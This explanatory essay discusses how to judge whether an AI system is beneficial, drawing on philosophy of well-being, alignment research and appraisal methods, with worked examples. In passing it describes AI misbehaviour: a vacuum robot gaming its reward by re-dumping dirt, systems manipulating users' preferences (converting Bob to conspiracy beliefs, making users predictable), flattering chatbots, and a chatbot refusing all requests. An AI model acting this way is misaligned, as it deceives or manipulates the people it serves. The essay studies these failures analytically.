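# How to Judge Whether an AI System Is Beneficial

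## What the question asks

An AI system is beneficial if the people it affects are better off, by some stated criterion, than they would have been without it. Developers, governments and standards bodies use the word "beneficial", often without stating the criterion. To judge a system, an evaluator has to decide what counts as better off and then find out what the system changed.

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of powerful technology. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory web page from the institute, opens with a sentence by him. "Everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence", he wrote, so amplifying human intelligence with AI "has the potential of helping civilization flourish like never before", but only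 "as long as we manage to keep the technology beneficial".

Tegmark makes a historical claim and a conditional one here. The historical claim is that intelligence produced the things people value in civilization. That is hard to dispute, but it covers only the good products. Intelligence also produced nuclear weapons, so history shows that more intelligence can do a great deal, but not that the result will be good. The conditional claim is that amplifying intelligence will help if the technology stays beneficial. If "beneficial" just means "making civilization flourish", this is true by definition and therefore uninformative. It becomes informative once someone explains separately how to recognise a beneficial system.

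Tegmark expanded on this condition in *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), an essay for the American broadcaster NPR. He expects people to thrive with advanced AI if their wisdom in managing technology outpaces its growing power. With fire and cars, people learned from their mistakes and invented extinguishers and seat belts. He thinks that strategy is unacceptable for superintelligent AI, because a single mistake could be too many. If he is right, people need evidence that such a system is beneficial before it does harm. He lists four steps: fund safety research, ban lethal autonomous weapons, share the wealth from AI so that everyone is better off, and think about what sort of future people want. The third step sets a strict criterion, since making everyone better off is much harder than making people better off on average. By including the fourth, he concedes that people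 still lack the larger criterion, which is what sort of future they want.

The hope of using computers to amplify human intelligence predates today's AI systems. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed giving that work to computers while people set the goals, chose the criteria and did the evaluating. He contrasted this partnership with automation, in which the remaining human operators are there "more to help than to be helped", and he expected it to last only until machines outdid the brain at most things. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing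 a person's capability to approach a complex problem, to comprehend it as far as they need to, and to solve it. He counted training among the means of doing so, alongside artifacts, language and methods, so the thing to be improved is a trained person together with their tools. Amplification in this sense means using AI to raise what a person can understand, decide or do, rather than to do the task for them. The output alone rarely shows which of the two has happened, since a correct proof may come from a student who now understands it or from one who copied it.

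### Capable, safe, useful, aligned

A capable system is good at reaching the goal its designers set. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explains why even a mathematical proof that a system will reach its goal does not show that the system is beneficial. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean. Nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to use as ψ, so a proof of this form cannot establish that a system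 is beneficial.

Safety is narrower than benefit. A chatbot that declines every request, for example, harms hardly anyone but doesn't help anyone either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, matching AI to the best set. He points out that systems could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people truly want.

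Sales are some evidence that an AI system is beneficial, since people do not usually keep paying for things that are no use to them. But how much buyers will pay depends on their wealth as well as on the benefit they receive. Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote a series of posts on AI benefits while working at OpenAI, observes in *AI Benefits Post 1* that a product for which rich customers will pay a lot can add far less to human welfare than one for poor customers who can pay little. Some benefits also go to people who never buy anything, as with AI that helps to limit climate change, and buyers may misjudge what a product is worth to them. O'Keefe therefore argues that revenue is not a substitute for measuring welfare, though he still expects markets to create and distribute many of AI's benefits.

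Alignment is the hardest of these to distinguish from benefit, because researchers use the word in several senses. Gabriel distinguishes six: an AI system may follow a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed; it may serve their objective interest; or it may do what it morally ought to do. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a Future of Life Institute open letter with more than 11,000 signatures, blurs some of these distinctions. It calls for "robust and beneficial" AI and then explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which describes alignment with people's wishes, even though those wishes can be bad.

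In *AI Benefits Post 2*, O'Keefe considers each kind of alignment on Gabriel's list. A system aligned with a person's instructions, intentions or preferences does what that person wants, which may not do any good. For example, an assistant that writes a flawless phishing email for a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives an example from existing products, in which systems optimized for user "engagement" gave people what their clicks suggested they wanted, and misinformation proliferated online. Alignment with a person's interest is also not enough, because it covers only that person, while a beneficial system has to serve many people or everyone. O'Keefe concludes that only a system aligned in the moral sense would be beneficial by definition. This can be disputed, because on rights-based moral theories, which Gabriel also discusses, an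 agent may have to respect one person's claim even when everybody else would gain from overriding it, so the right action may not be the one that does the most good.

O'Keefe notes that AI need not be well aligned to be beneficial, though alignment might help. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to talk customers out of cancelling a subscription, but the chatbot misreads its instructions and explains how to cancel. The customers are better off, even though the chatbot didn't do what the company wanted.

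### Benefit as stakeholders perceive it

*Beneficial AI systems* (2025), also known as TR 21221:2025, is a report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for industry. It starts from the premise that stakeholders perceive an AI system as beneficial when it works as designed, is trustworthy, and serves a purpose responsibly, so that it creates lasting net positive value for them. It divides stakeholders into those who make the system, those who use it, and those who represent or feel its wider impact, such as communities, advocates and regulators. It says each group can be expected to judge by its own values. *Beneficial AI*, an early set of slides by JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for the report, says benefit lies "in the eyes of the beholders".

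The drafters define value as benefit minus cost, but they admit that the subtraction often cannot be done. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone would weigh the cultural benefit of preserving a nearly lost language against the cost of developing and running the model. They advise treating value as a set of components (functional, personal, societal, cultural, intellectual, economic, environmental and social) without combining them into a total. For serious harms, they suggest assigning a cost so high that it cancels the benefits.

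This vocabulary is workable for a meeting, but it leaves most of the verdict undecided. The producer may perceive a benefit where the neighbours perceive a harm, and the premise supplies no rule for choosing between them. Perceptions can also be mistaken, as when a user feels helped but is worse off. Whoever decides what counts as a prohibitive cost can therefore determine the verdict. The premise also includes no baseline for comparison. Systems can be labelled beneficial before the evidence is available. The committee's slides present four tabulated cases as beneficial AI systems, but in three of them the entry for trustworthiness, which the definition requires, is "Not available at this time". One reason ISO/IEC give for the work is to prevent an unjustified negative attitude to AI in society, so the framework is better suited to presenting a case for a system than to testing one.

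### What a verdict must specify

A verdict that others can check has to specify which system in which use, compared with what baseline, for whom, by what criterion, and over what period.

Whether an AI system is beneficial depends as much on how it is used as on the system. The same language model can give a pupil a hint or write the whole essay, so "AI is beneficial" is too vague to be true or false.

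The baseline for judging benefit is what would have happened without the AI system. O'Keefe compares against a scenario in which the would-be benefactor does nothing, so he doesn't count what the market would have supplied anyway. The JTC 1/SC 42 slides include a chatbot that sorts patients' symptoms and refers some patients to a doctor, in a service with over five million users in India. Even a mediocre chatbot may help patients who would otherwise have seen nobody, but it has to be very good to help those who would have seen a doctor promptly.

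"For whom" covers people who never touch the system, and it covers the losers whom an average conceals.

The criterion defines what counts as better off, and philosophers disagree about this. Whichever definition evaluators use, they need to separate outcomes from proxies. An outcome is a change in people's lives that matters in itself, such as a change in survival, knowledge or loneliness. A proxy is an easier measurement that stands in for it, such as accuracy, time saved or user ratings. ISO/IEC include another case, a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A pathologist working alone had an error rate of 3.4 per cent on the test slides, and combining the pathologist's predictions with an AI system's cut it to 0.52 per cent. The committee's presentation lists better patient survival among the impacts, but the competition measured how accurately slides were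 read. Survival also depends on what doctors do next and whether treatment works. The lower error rate is a good reason to run a study of patients, but it cannot replace that study.

The answer also depends on the period measured. A gain can fade or turn into a loss, and early costs, such as training, can make a good system look bad in its first month.

### One tutor, several verdicts

Suppose a school with 200 thirteen-year-olds buys an AI maths tutor that gives hints on homework. It has licences for only 100 of them, so it draws lots. This is a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the AI system, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the system. The pupils without the tutor carry on as before, and their results are the baseline. If the school had asked for volunteers instead, the keener pupils might have come forward, and they would probably have done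 better even without the tutor.

After one term, the tutor group averages 85 out of 100 on homework and the other pupils average 65. Homework marks are a poor proxy because the tutor group had help with the work. In an exam taken without the tutor, the tutor group averages 66 and the others 60. The exam is also a proxy, but it is closer to the outcome the school wants, which is for pupils to know more mathematics. Given these answers, the tutor is beneficial. Each row of the table changes one answer and keeps the other four.

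| What the verdict specifies | Original answer | Changed answer | Result with the changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and use | Hints on homework | Full solutions on request | Exam average of 55, against 60 without the tutor |
| Baseline | No extra help | Small-group lessons with a teacher, for the same money | 66 with the tutor, 70 with the teacher |
| For whom | The average pupil | The weakest quarter | 6 points lower with the tutor; the other pupils gain 10 |
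| Criterion | Exam mark | Wish to go on with maths | 40 per cent with the tutor, 50 per cent without |
| Period | One term | The exam a year later | 57 with the tutor, 60 without |

Each of these plausible changes reverses the verdict. The company that sells the tutor, the head teacher and the parent of a struggling child could each cite an accurate figure and still disagree about whether the tutor is beneficial.

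The trial as the school ran it cannot settle all five rows. A comparison with small-group lessons needs a third group in the draw, and one with full solutions needs a fourth. The row on the weakest pupils also includes too few pupils to rule out chance. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. Between two groups of 100, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 2 points (15 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.1), so a gain of 6 is hard to attribute to chance. The weakest quarter is only about 25 pupils in each group, and chance then typically moves the gap by about 4 points (15 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 4.2). Their loss of 6 could be real or due to chance, and a head teacher who cares most about those pupils would need several more schools in the trial to find out.

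## What counts as a benefit

An evaluator who asks whether people are better off needs an account of what makes a life go better. Philosophers have several accounts, which lead to the same conclusion in easy cases. A drug that cures a painful illness makes a patient feel better, gives her what she wants, restores her health and lets her do more. The accounts lead to different conclusions about things that people enjoy but that may not be good for them, such as companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend.

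Suppose Ruth, a lonely widow of 74, subscribes to a chatbot. She used to spend five evenings a week watching television, one singing in a choir and one on the phone to her sister. Now she talks to the chatbot for two hours every evening. She enjoys it and would hate to lose it, but she has left the choir and rarely speaks to her sister. Ruth is invented, but her case helps show which facts matter on each account. Only experiments can establish what such products do to real people.

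### Four accounts of a good life

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Their best argument is that nobody needs a further reason to want agony to stop, whereas money or exercise seems to matter mainly because of how it makes people feel. Robert Nozick gave the standard objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel and not only to feel as if they had. Hedonists reply that people may refuse just because they are attached to the lives they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

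A hedonist would add up how good Ruth's evenings feel to her. Suppose she rates each hour from −10 (misery) to 10 (bliss), and gives television 3, the phone calls 6, the choir 8 and the chatbot 5. Her old week comes to 58 (5 × 2 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 8) and her new one to 70 (7 × 2 × 5), so the chatbot benefits her. If the novelty wears off and her rating drops to 4, the new week comes to 56 and the chatbot slightly harms her. Only her ratings count, so it doesn't matter that she isn't talking to a person. The hedonist would need a separate sum for her sister's evenings.

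On the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. This allows for people wanting different things, and no outsider has to rank their lives. It also explains why someone might refuse Nozick's machine. But people want many things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping that she recovers and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, his wish has come true, but his own life is no better. People also want things out of ignorance, like a thirsty man reaching for a glass that he doesn't know is poisoned. Defenders reply by counting only wishes that are about one's own life and would survive better information. Ruth wants her chatbot, so on this view it benefits her unless she would change her mind if she learned something new, such as that the choir won't keep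 her place.

Others think that some things, usually including friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. John Rawls's example of a gifted man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass supports this view, because many people feel that the man's life lacks something even though he is content and gets what he wants. The standard objection is that it is odd to call something good for a person who is indifferent to it, and that the list seems to reflect the tastes of whoever wrote it. In reply, some defenders count an item only when the person also takes some satisfaction in it. They add that hedonism is also a list, with one item. Friendship requires each friend to care about the other. If the chatbot doesn't care about Ruth, her week contains less friendship than it did, however warm the conversations feel.

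The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge people's well-being by their capabilities, the things they are really able to do and be. Sen separates these from what people actually do. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. He argues that neither possessions nor contentment shows how well off people are, because a bicycle isn't much use to someone who cannot ride it, and people in lasting hardship may learn to be content with little.

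Sen leaves the choice of capabilities to public debate. Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), lists ten that a decent society owes everyone up to some threshold, including bodily health, play, practical reason and affiliation with other people. Critics object that a philosopher should not write such a list for other cultures. She replies that people are free not to use the capabilities on the list, and that each society can fill in the details.

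Judging Ruth's chatbot by capabilities requires finding out whether she could still spend her evenings as she used to. She has lost little if the choir would take her back and she still has the confidence to go. But if the choir has folded because other members also stayed at home, or if she can no longer easily talk with people who interrupt and disagree, the chatbot has left her with fewer options, even if she never tries to go back and so never finds out.

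### Is intelligence good in itself?

Tegmark's hope rests on amplifying intelligence, which seems to fit into the first two accounts only as a means. AI researchers usually define it as a means too. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives the field's standard definition, on which a machine is more intelligent the better its behaviour is likely to serve the goals it has. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Intelligence in this sense helps people achieve harmful ends, such as poisoning, as well as good ones, such as healing.

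Most objective-list theories of well-being include understanding, so a person who comes to understand a proof has gained something even if they never use it. This is a reason to value AI that amplifies human intelligence, but the machine's own intelligence counts as a benefit here only if it helps someone understand more.

The more ambitious claim is that intelligence improves people's aims as well as their means. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people often change their goals as they learn more and grow wiser, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. For example, evolution in effect optimised people to pass on their genes, but once people understood this, they routinely subverted it with contraception. A changed goal can be a worse one, however, and Tegmark himself fears that an AI system built to protect human values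 might one day find that goal as banal as people find compulsive reproduction. Intelligence is therefore best treated as a means when judging an AI system, though human understanding may be an exception.

### Russell's definition of beneficial machines

Russell (2019), writing in the *New York Times*, defined machines as beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". His definition replaces the machine's objectives with people's because he thinks the standard definition of intelligence suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but is a mistake for machines, which are not. The difficulty is that "our objectives are in us", as BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* puts it.

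Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles to deal with this. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do. Russell models the result as an "assistance game", in which a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are.

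Uncertainty about what a person wants makes the machine defer to her. Suppose Ruth's AI assistant might book her a weekend by the sea. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would love it (worth 10 to her) and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it (−10). Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, and she says yes only when she would love the trip, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The same reasoning favours letting her switch the machine off.

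Russell's definition describes a well-designed machine more than it provides a test of results. It depends on what the machine can be expected to achieve, so a machine that meets it may still do harm. It also gives no baseline for comparison. The open problems Russell lists include how to act for several people at once, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to decide for someone whose preferences change.

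The case for asking also depends on Ruth's answer. If she says yes to whatever the assistant suggests, the expected value of asking falls back to 2.

### When preferences mislead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for AI, because people construct them from values and reasons. It allows that when people want the wrong thing because they lack facts or haven't thought enough, an AI system can aim at what they would want if they knew more or thought harder. The system has to guess what a better-informed version of the person would want, but that question at least has an answer.

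Ratings of AI output are also weaker evidence of benefit than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people developers ask to rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it makes their own lives better.

Preferences that have adapted to poor conditions are harder to correct, a problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Sen and Nussbaum. After years of living alone, Ruth may want little company because she has had so little. She may know all the relevant facts and still not want more. But an evaluator can't discount every adapted preference. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has adapted too, and few people would consider her love of chess a further misfortune. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to look at what each woman is able to do or which goods her life contains, and so has to use standards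 from rival accounts of benefit.

The AI system itself can also change what people want. For example, Russell says that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the general problem mathematically. Standard models give a person one fixed function that scores what the AI system does. This one gives the person a different function for each state of mind, and the system's actions can change that state.

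In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially scores each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If each exposure is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, three exposures come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him. Bob's original preferences oppose every exposure, even after he becomes a believer, and his new preferences favour every exposure, so no course of action is best by both.

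Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preferences count. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that before she had the chatbot she dreaded losing the choir, and that she no longer minds.

| Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has each evening, as they change | The chatbot gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her early doubts count for nothing, so it gains even more by changing her mind |
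| Those she had at the start | She can never change her mind, and may end up unhappy in the service of an old wish |
| Those she would have had without the chatbot | It gets no credit for improving her outlook, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has each evening, if the chatbot leaves them to develop as they would have anyway | Almost any real conversation might break the condition |
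| Those she has tonight, ignoring the future | Flattery that pleases her now and costs her later still pays |
| One set that somebody designates as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the chatbot worse than no chatbot | Often the only thing that passes is doing nothing |

They suggest that the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles the second rule, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This would help explain why chatbots flatter users.

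The last rule is the most useful for an evaluator. Carroll and colleagues call a system's behaviour π "unambiguously desirable" if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every θ, where θ is a state of mind the person could reach and EU_θ is the expected total score as judged from that state. They worry that the rule is too cautious, and for Bob it rules out everything except leaving him alone. But a chatbot that took over only Ruth's five television evenings would probably satisfy her both as she was when she dreaded losing the choir and as she is now. By her own ratings, it would also give her the most pleasant week, at 78 (5 × 2 × 5 + 12 + 16).

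These examples are tiny and use scores that nobody has measured, but they are enough to show that each rule can fail. Because everyone's preferences are fully known in the model, the examples also show that better data about what people want would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

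Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the standards of its role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard, and it lets a person's values grow without manipulating them. This approach works best for roles that people already understand, such as a tutor's. People have a much less settled idea of what a good companion owes Ruth.

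### Tegmark's four principles

In chapter 7 of *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark draws together ideas from several ethical traditions into four principles for the future of life:

- Utilitarianism: maximise positive conscious experience and minimise suffering.
- Diversity: a varied set of positive experiences is better than many repetitions of one, even if that one is the best possible.
- Autonomy: conscious beings and societies should be free to pursue their own goals, unless this conflicts with an overriding principle.
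- Legacy: the future should fit what most people today would call happy, and avoid what nearly everyone today would call terrible.

Tegmark's four principles of utilitarianism, diversity, autonomy and legacy are each plausible, but they conflict. If choir practice were the best experience available, a strict utilitarian would fill every evening with it, which the diversity principle rules out. Someone who insists on a lonely and unpleasant life is using their autonomy to give up good experiences. Under the legacy principle, people alive today can veto how later generations live, although many Europeans in 1600 would have called a country without an established church terrible. Tegmark says that autonomy gives way to an "overriding" principle, but he doesn't rank the four.

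We need that ranking to judge Ruth's case. The chatbot is better on utilitarian grounds as long as she rates it at 5. It is worse for diversity, because her week used to include three kinds of evening and now has seven similar ones. It is better for autonomy if the choice was really hers. On legacy, people today would probably disagree about whether a society is happy when its old people spend their evenings talking to machines.

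Tegmark's 2014 paper explains why he might settle for principles that conflict with each other. In it, he doubts that anyone can state a single final goal for a superintelligent AI. Strictly, such a goal would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and physicists don't know whether time has a well-defined end. Words such as "good" and "meaningful" grew out of human evolution, so a far more intelligent system might find that they have no precise meaning. He compares this to a machine that is programmed to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven and then discovers that there are no souls.

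Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. Some quantities would stay well defined, such as entropy (roughly, disorder), computing capacity, or the amount of consciousness if one theory of it is right. But maximising entropy leads to a uniform, dead universe, and maximising consciousness would mean preferring ten billion people in unbearable pain to nine billion happy ones.

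Tegmark's argument is about giving a goal to a machine that will pursue it without limit. A criterion for judging an existing system can be less precise. He says that goals for bounded tasks, such as driving somewhere legally, are usually clear enough, and doctors judge treatments by their effect on health without defining health in terms of particles. A vague criterion becomes dangerous when developers train a system to maximise it, because the system may then find cases that fit the wording but not the intended meaning. A well-being score can therefore be a reasonable way to study Ruth's chatbot but a bad target for training it.

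### Flourishing and paternalism

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build AI systems that actively support flourishing as well as remain safe. A chatbot can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users, for example. The paper takes flourishing to cover physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. It compares AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness for decades and only later studied what makes lives go well. Its authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

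Laukkonen and colleagues do not choose between theories of well-being. They include pleasure, desire and objective goods, and add perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human excellences such as courage and practical wisdom. They expect these to reinforce one another, because virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. But they accept that the parts of flourishing "do not reliably align". Ruth, for example, has become more satisfied while her close relationships have withered. Their account gives an evaluator a good list of things to check, but the evaluator must still work out how to combine them into a verdict.

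They would also ask whether Ruth's chatbot is a scaffold that helps her grow or a crutch she comes to depend on. To find out, they want long-term studies that track changes in users' skills, resilience and independence as well as their mood. If Ruth practises difficult conversations with the chatbot and then rings her sister, it is a scaffold. Given how she spends her evenings now, it looks more like a crutch.

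An obvious objection to this approach is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. A company that builds its idea of a good life into a chatbot can steer millions of people towards it without their noticing. Laukkonen and colleagues raise this objection and answer that users should set their own goals. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions. Others may authorise one to hold them to their longer-term aims, as a client hires a lawyer for her judgement but keeps the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

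The distinction works well in clear cases. If the company secretly made the chatbot duller on Thursdays to push Ruth back to choir, that would be imposition. If she had told the chatbot in her first week that she wanted company but didn't want to lose the choir, a Thursday reminder would be guidance she had asked for.

The rule that users author their own goals works less well when a user changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both instructions are Alice's, so the rule doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist a user's current stated wishes. And if a chatbot has changed what a user wants, its maker has influenced the goals she now writes.

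Many users will also never write any goals, so the developer's default will apply to them. Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities and competing organisations supply alternatives, which would at least give people a choice of defaults. For Ruth, a reasonable default might be a chatbot that asks every few months what she wants from it and tells her how her evenings have changed since she last answered. That would inform her answer, though her fondness for the chatbot might still influence it.

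## From separate effects to one verdict

An evaluator who has chosen a criterion and measured what an AI system changed still needs a rule for combining the effects into one verdict. Some people gain, others lose, and many of the effects are only probable.

### Adding up expected effects

The usual rule is to add. For each person and each possible outcome, the evaluator multiplies the change in probability by the value of the outcome, and then sums the results:

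expected net benefit = Σᵢ Σₒ [pᵢ(o, with the system) − pᵢ(o, at baseline)] × vᵢ(o)

Here i stands for a person, o for an outcome, p for its probability and v for its value, which is negative if the outcome is bad.

Suppose a council replaces its telephone advice line on energy bills with an AI adviser. A household that finds a better tariff saves £200 a year. Of the 1,000 households that use the service, 800 have the national median income. The AI adviser raises their chance of finding a better tariff from 40 to 70 per cent, so each gains an expected £60 (0.3 × £200). The other 200 have half the median income, and many of them find the adviser harder to use than the phone. Their chance drops from 60 to 10 per cent, so each loses an expected £100 (0.5 × £200). Leaving running costs aside, the net benefit is £48,000 − £20,000 = £28,000.

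This sum treats every pound alike, although £100 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, corrects for this with a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

For households on half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Their loss of £20,000 then counts as about £49,200, and the adviser's score falls from £28,000 to about −£1,200. The Treasury requires analysts to show the weighted and unweighted figures side by side, so that ministers can see how the weighting changes the result.

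The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. With an exponent of 1.2, the adviser would score about +£2,000. The total changes sign at 1.26, which the Treasury calls a switching value and tells analysts to calculate for the option they prefer. Here 1.26 is so close to the official estimate of 1.3 that the sign of the total deserves little trust.

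Income weights rest on the idea that the same money does more for a poor person. Prioritarians go further and hold that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, even if the gain is no larger. The school maths tutor lowered exam scores by 6 points for the weakest quarter of pupils and raised them by 10 for the others. With equal weights, the net gain for 100 pupils is 75 × 10 − 25 × 6 = 600 points, an average of 6 per pupil. The losses would cancel the gains only if the head teacher counted a weak pupil's point as worth five of anyone else's. If she thinks double weight is about right, the gains still outweigh the losses.

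### What a false alarm costs

Medical researchers have a method that makes the value judgement explicit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis in 2006 to judge diagnostic tests and prediction models by the decisions that follow from them. Its central formula is:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (ill patients the test identifies as ill), FP is the number of false positives (healthy patients it identifies as ill), and n is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk of illness at which a doctor would treat.

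The weight t/(1 − t) comes from the threshold t, the risk at which the doctor is undecided about treating. At that risk, the expected good of treating equals the expected harm: t × (good of treating an ill patient) = (1 − t) × (harm of treating a healthy one). The harm of one needless treatment is therefore t/(1 − t) times the good of one needed treatment, or 1/9 of it at a threshold of 10 per cent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a doctor with that threshold considers a missed case nine times worse than an unnecessary intervention.

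For example, a hospital uses an AI alarm for a dangerous infection on 1,000 patients, 120 of whom are ill. The alarm rings for 90 ill patients and 200 healthy ones. The table compares using the alarm with treating everyone and treating no one.

| Threshold for treating | Needless treatments as bad as one missed case | Alarm | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0 |
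| 10% | 9 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.023 | −0.173 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.043 | −0.467 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10 per cent, the alarm's score is 0.09 − 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.068, which is as good as finding 68 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. At 40 per cent, it is 0.09 − 0.2 × 2/3 = −0.043, so a doctor with that threshold would do better to ignore the alarm and treat no one. The two doctors have the same evidence about the alarm and disagree only about how bad a false alarm is.

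The threshold depends on evidence about the treatment as well as on taste. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 per cent of patients an equally serious side effect. Treatment then makes sense only for patients whose risk is above 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the drug lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, which only offsets the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 per cent. New evidence about a treatment can therefore change the verdict on an alarm even if the alarm performs as before.

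### Floors

If an evaluator adds up benefits and harms, many small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to one person, which many people reject. Suppose an AI system saves each user an hour a year but leads a court to jail one innocent person. If the evaluator counts the jailing as a million times worse than a lost hour, the system counts as beneficial once it has more than a million users. Giving the jailing more weight only raises the number of users required.

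A floor is a minimum, for a person or group, that gains to others may not offset. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes four kinds: basic flourishing (such as health and material security), agency (such as freedom from manipulation and the ability to leave), distribution (no severe harm to a minority for the sake of small gains to many) and the planet. An evaluator can enforce a floor by rejecting any system that breaches it, or by ranking systems first on how well they protect it and using totals only to break ties. She can also give the people at risk a veto. A steep penalty for breaching the floor is weaker, because enough small gains can still outweigh it.

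Floors are hard to apply to risk. Driverless cars might cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 50 and halve everyone's risk of dying on the road, but some of the 50 would have survived with human drivers. If the floor protects each person from being killed by the new system, it rules out the cars, even though every resident had reason to want them. If it limits each person's risk beforehand, it allows them. The second version seems better here, but someone has to say how much risk is too much.

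### A three-part test

Ruan, a researcher at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, combines the sum with floors. The preprint is about economies in which AI can do most valuable cognitive work and prices become a poor guide to what is good for people, but its test can be used on current systems. A system is net-positive only if it meets three conditions:

- Its value, adjusted for risk, is positive against a credible baseline.
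- It breaches no floor.
- No group suffers severe or irreversible harm that the total hides.

The council's energy adviser meets the first condition if a pound counts the same for every household, but fails it under the Treasury's weights. It probably breaches no floor if the poorer households can afford to lose £100 a year, but it may breach one if some of them turn off the heating. The total certainly hides their loss, but Ruan gives no measure of severity for deciding whether that loss is bad enough to fail the third condition.

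That condition overlaps with the floor on distribution, but it usefully requires the evaluator to check for severe harms hidden in the total. She cannot rule them out until she has broken the total down by group, so a study that reports only averages is never enough to pass a system.

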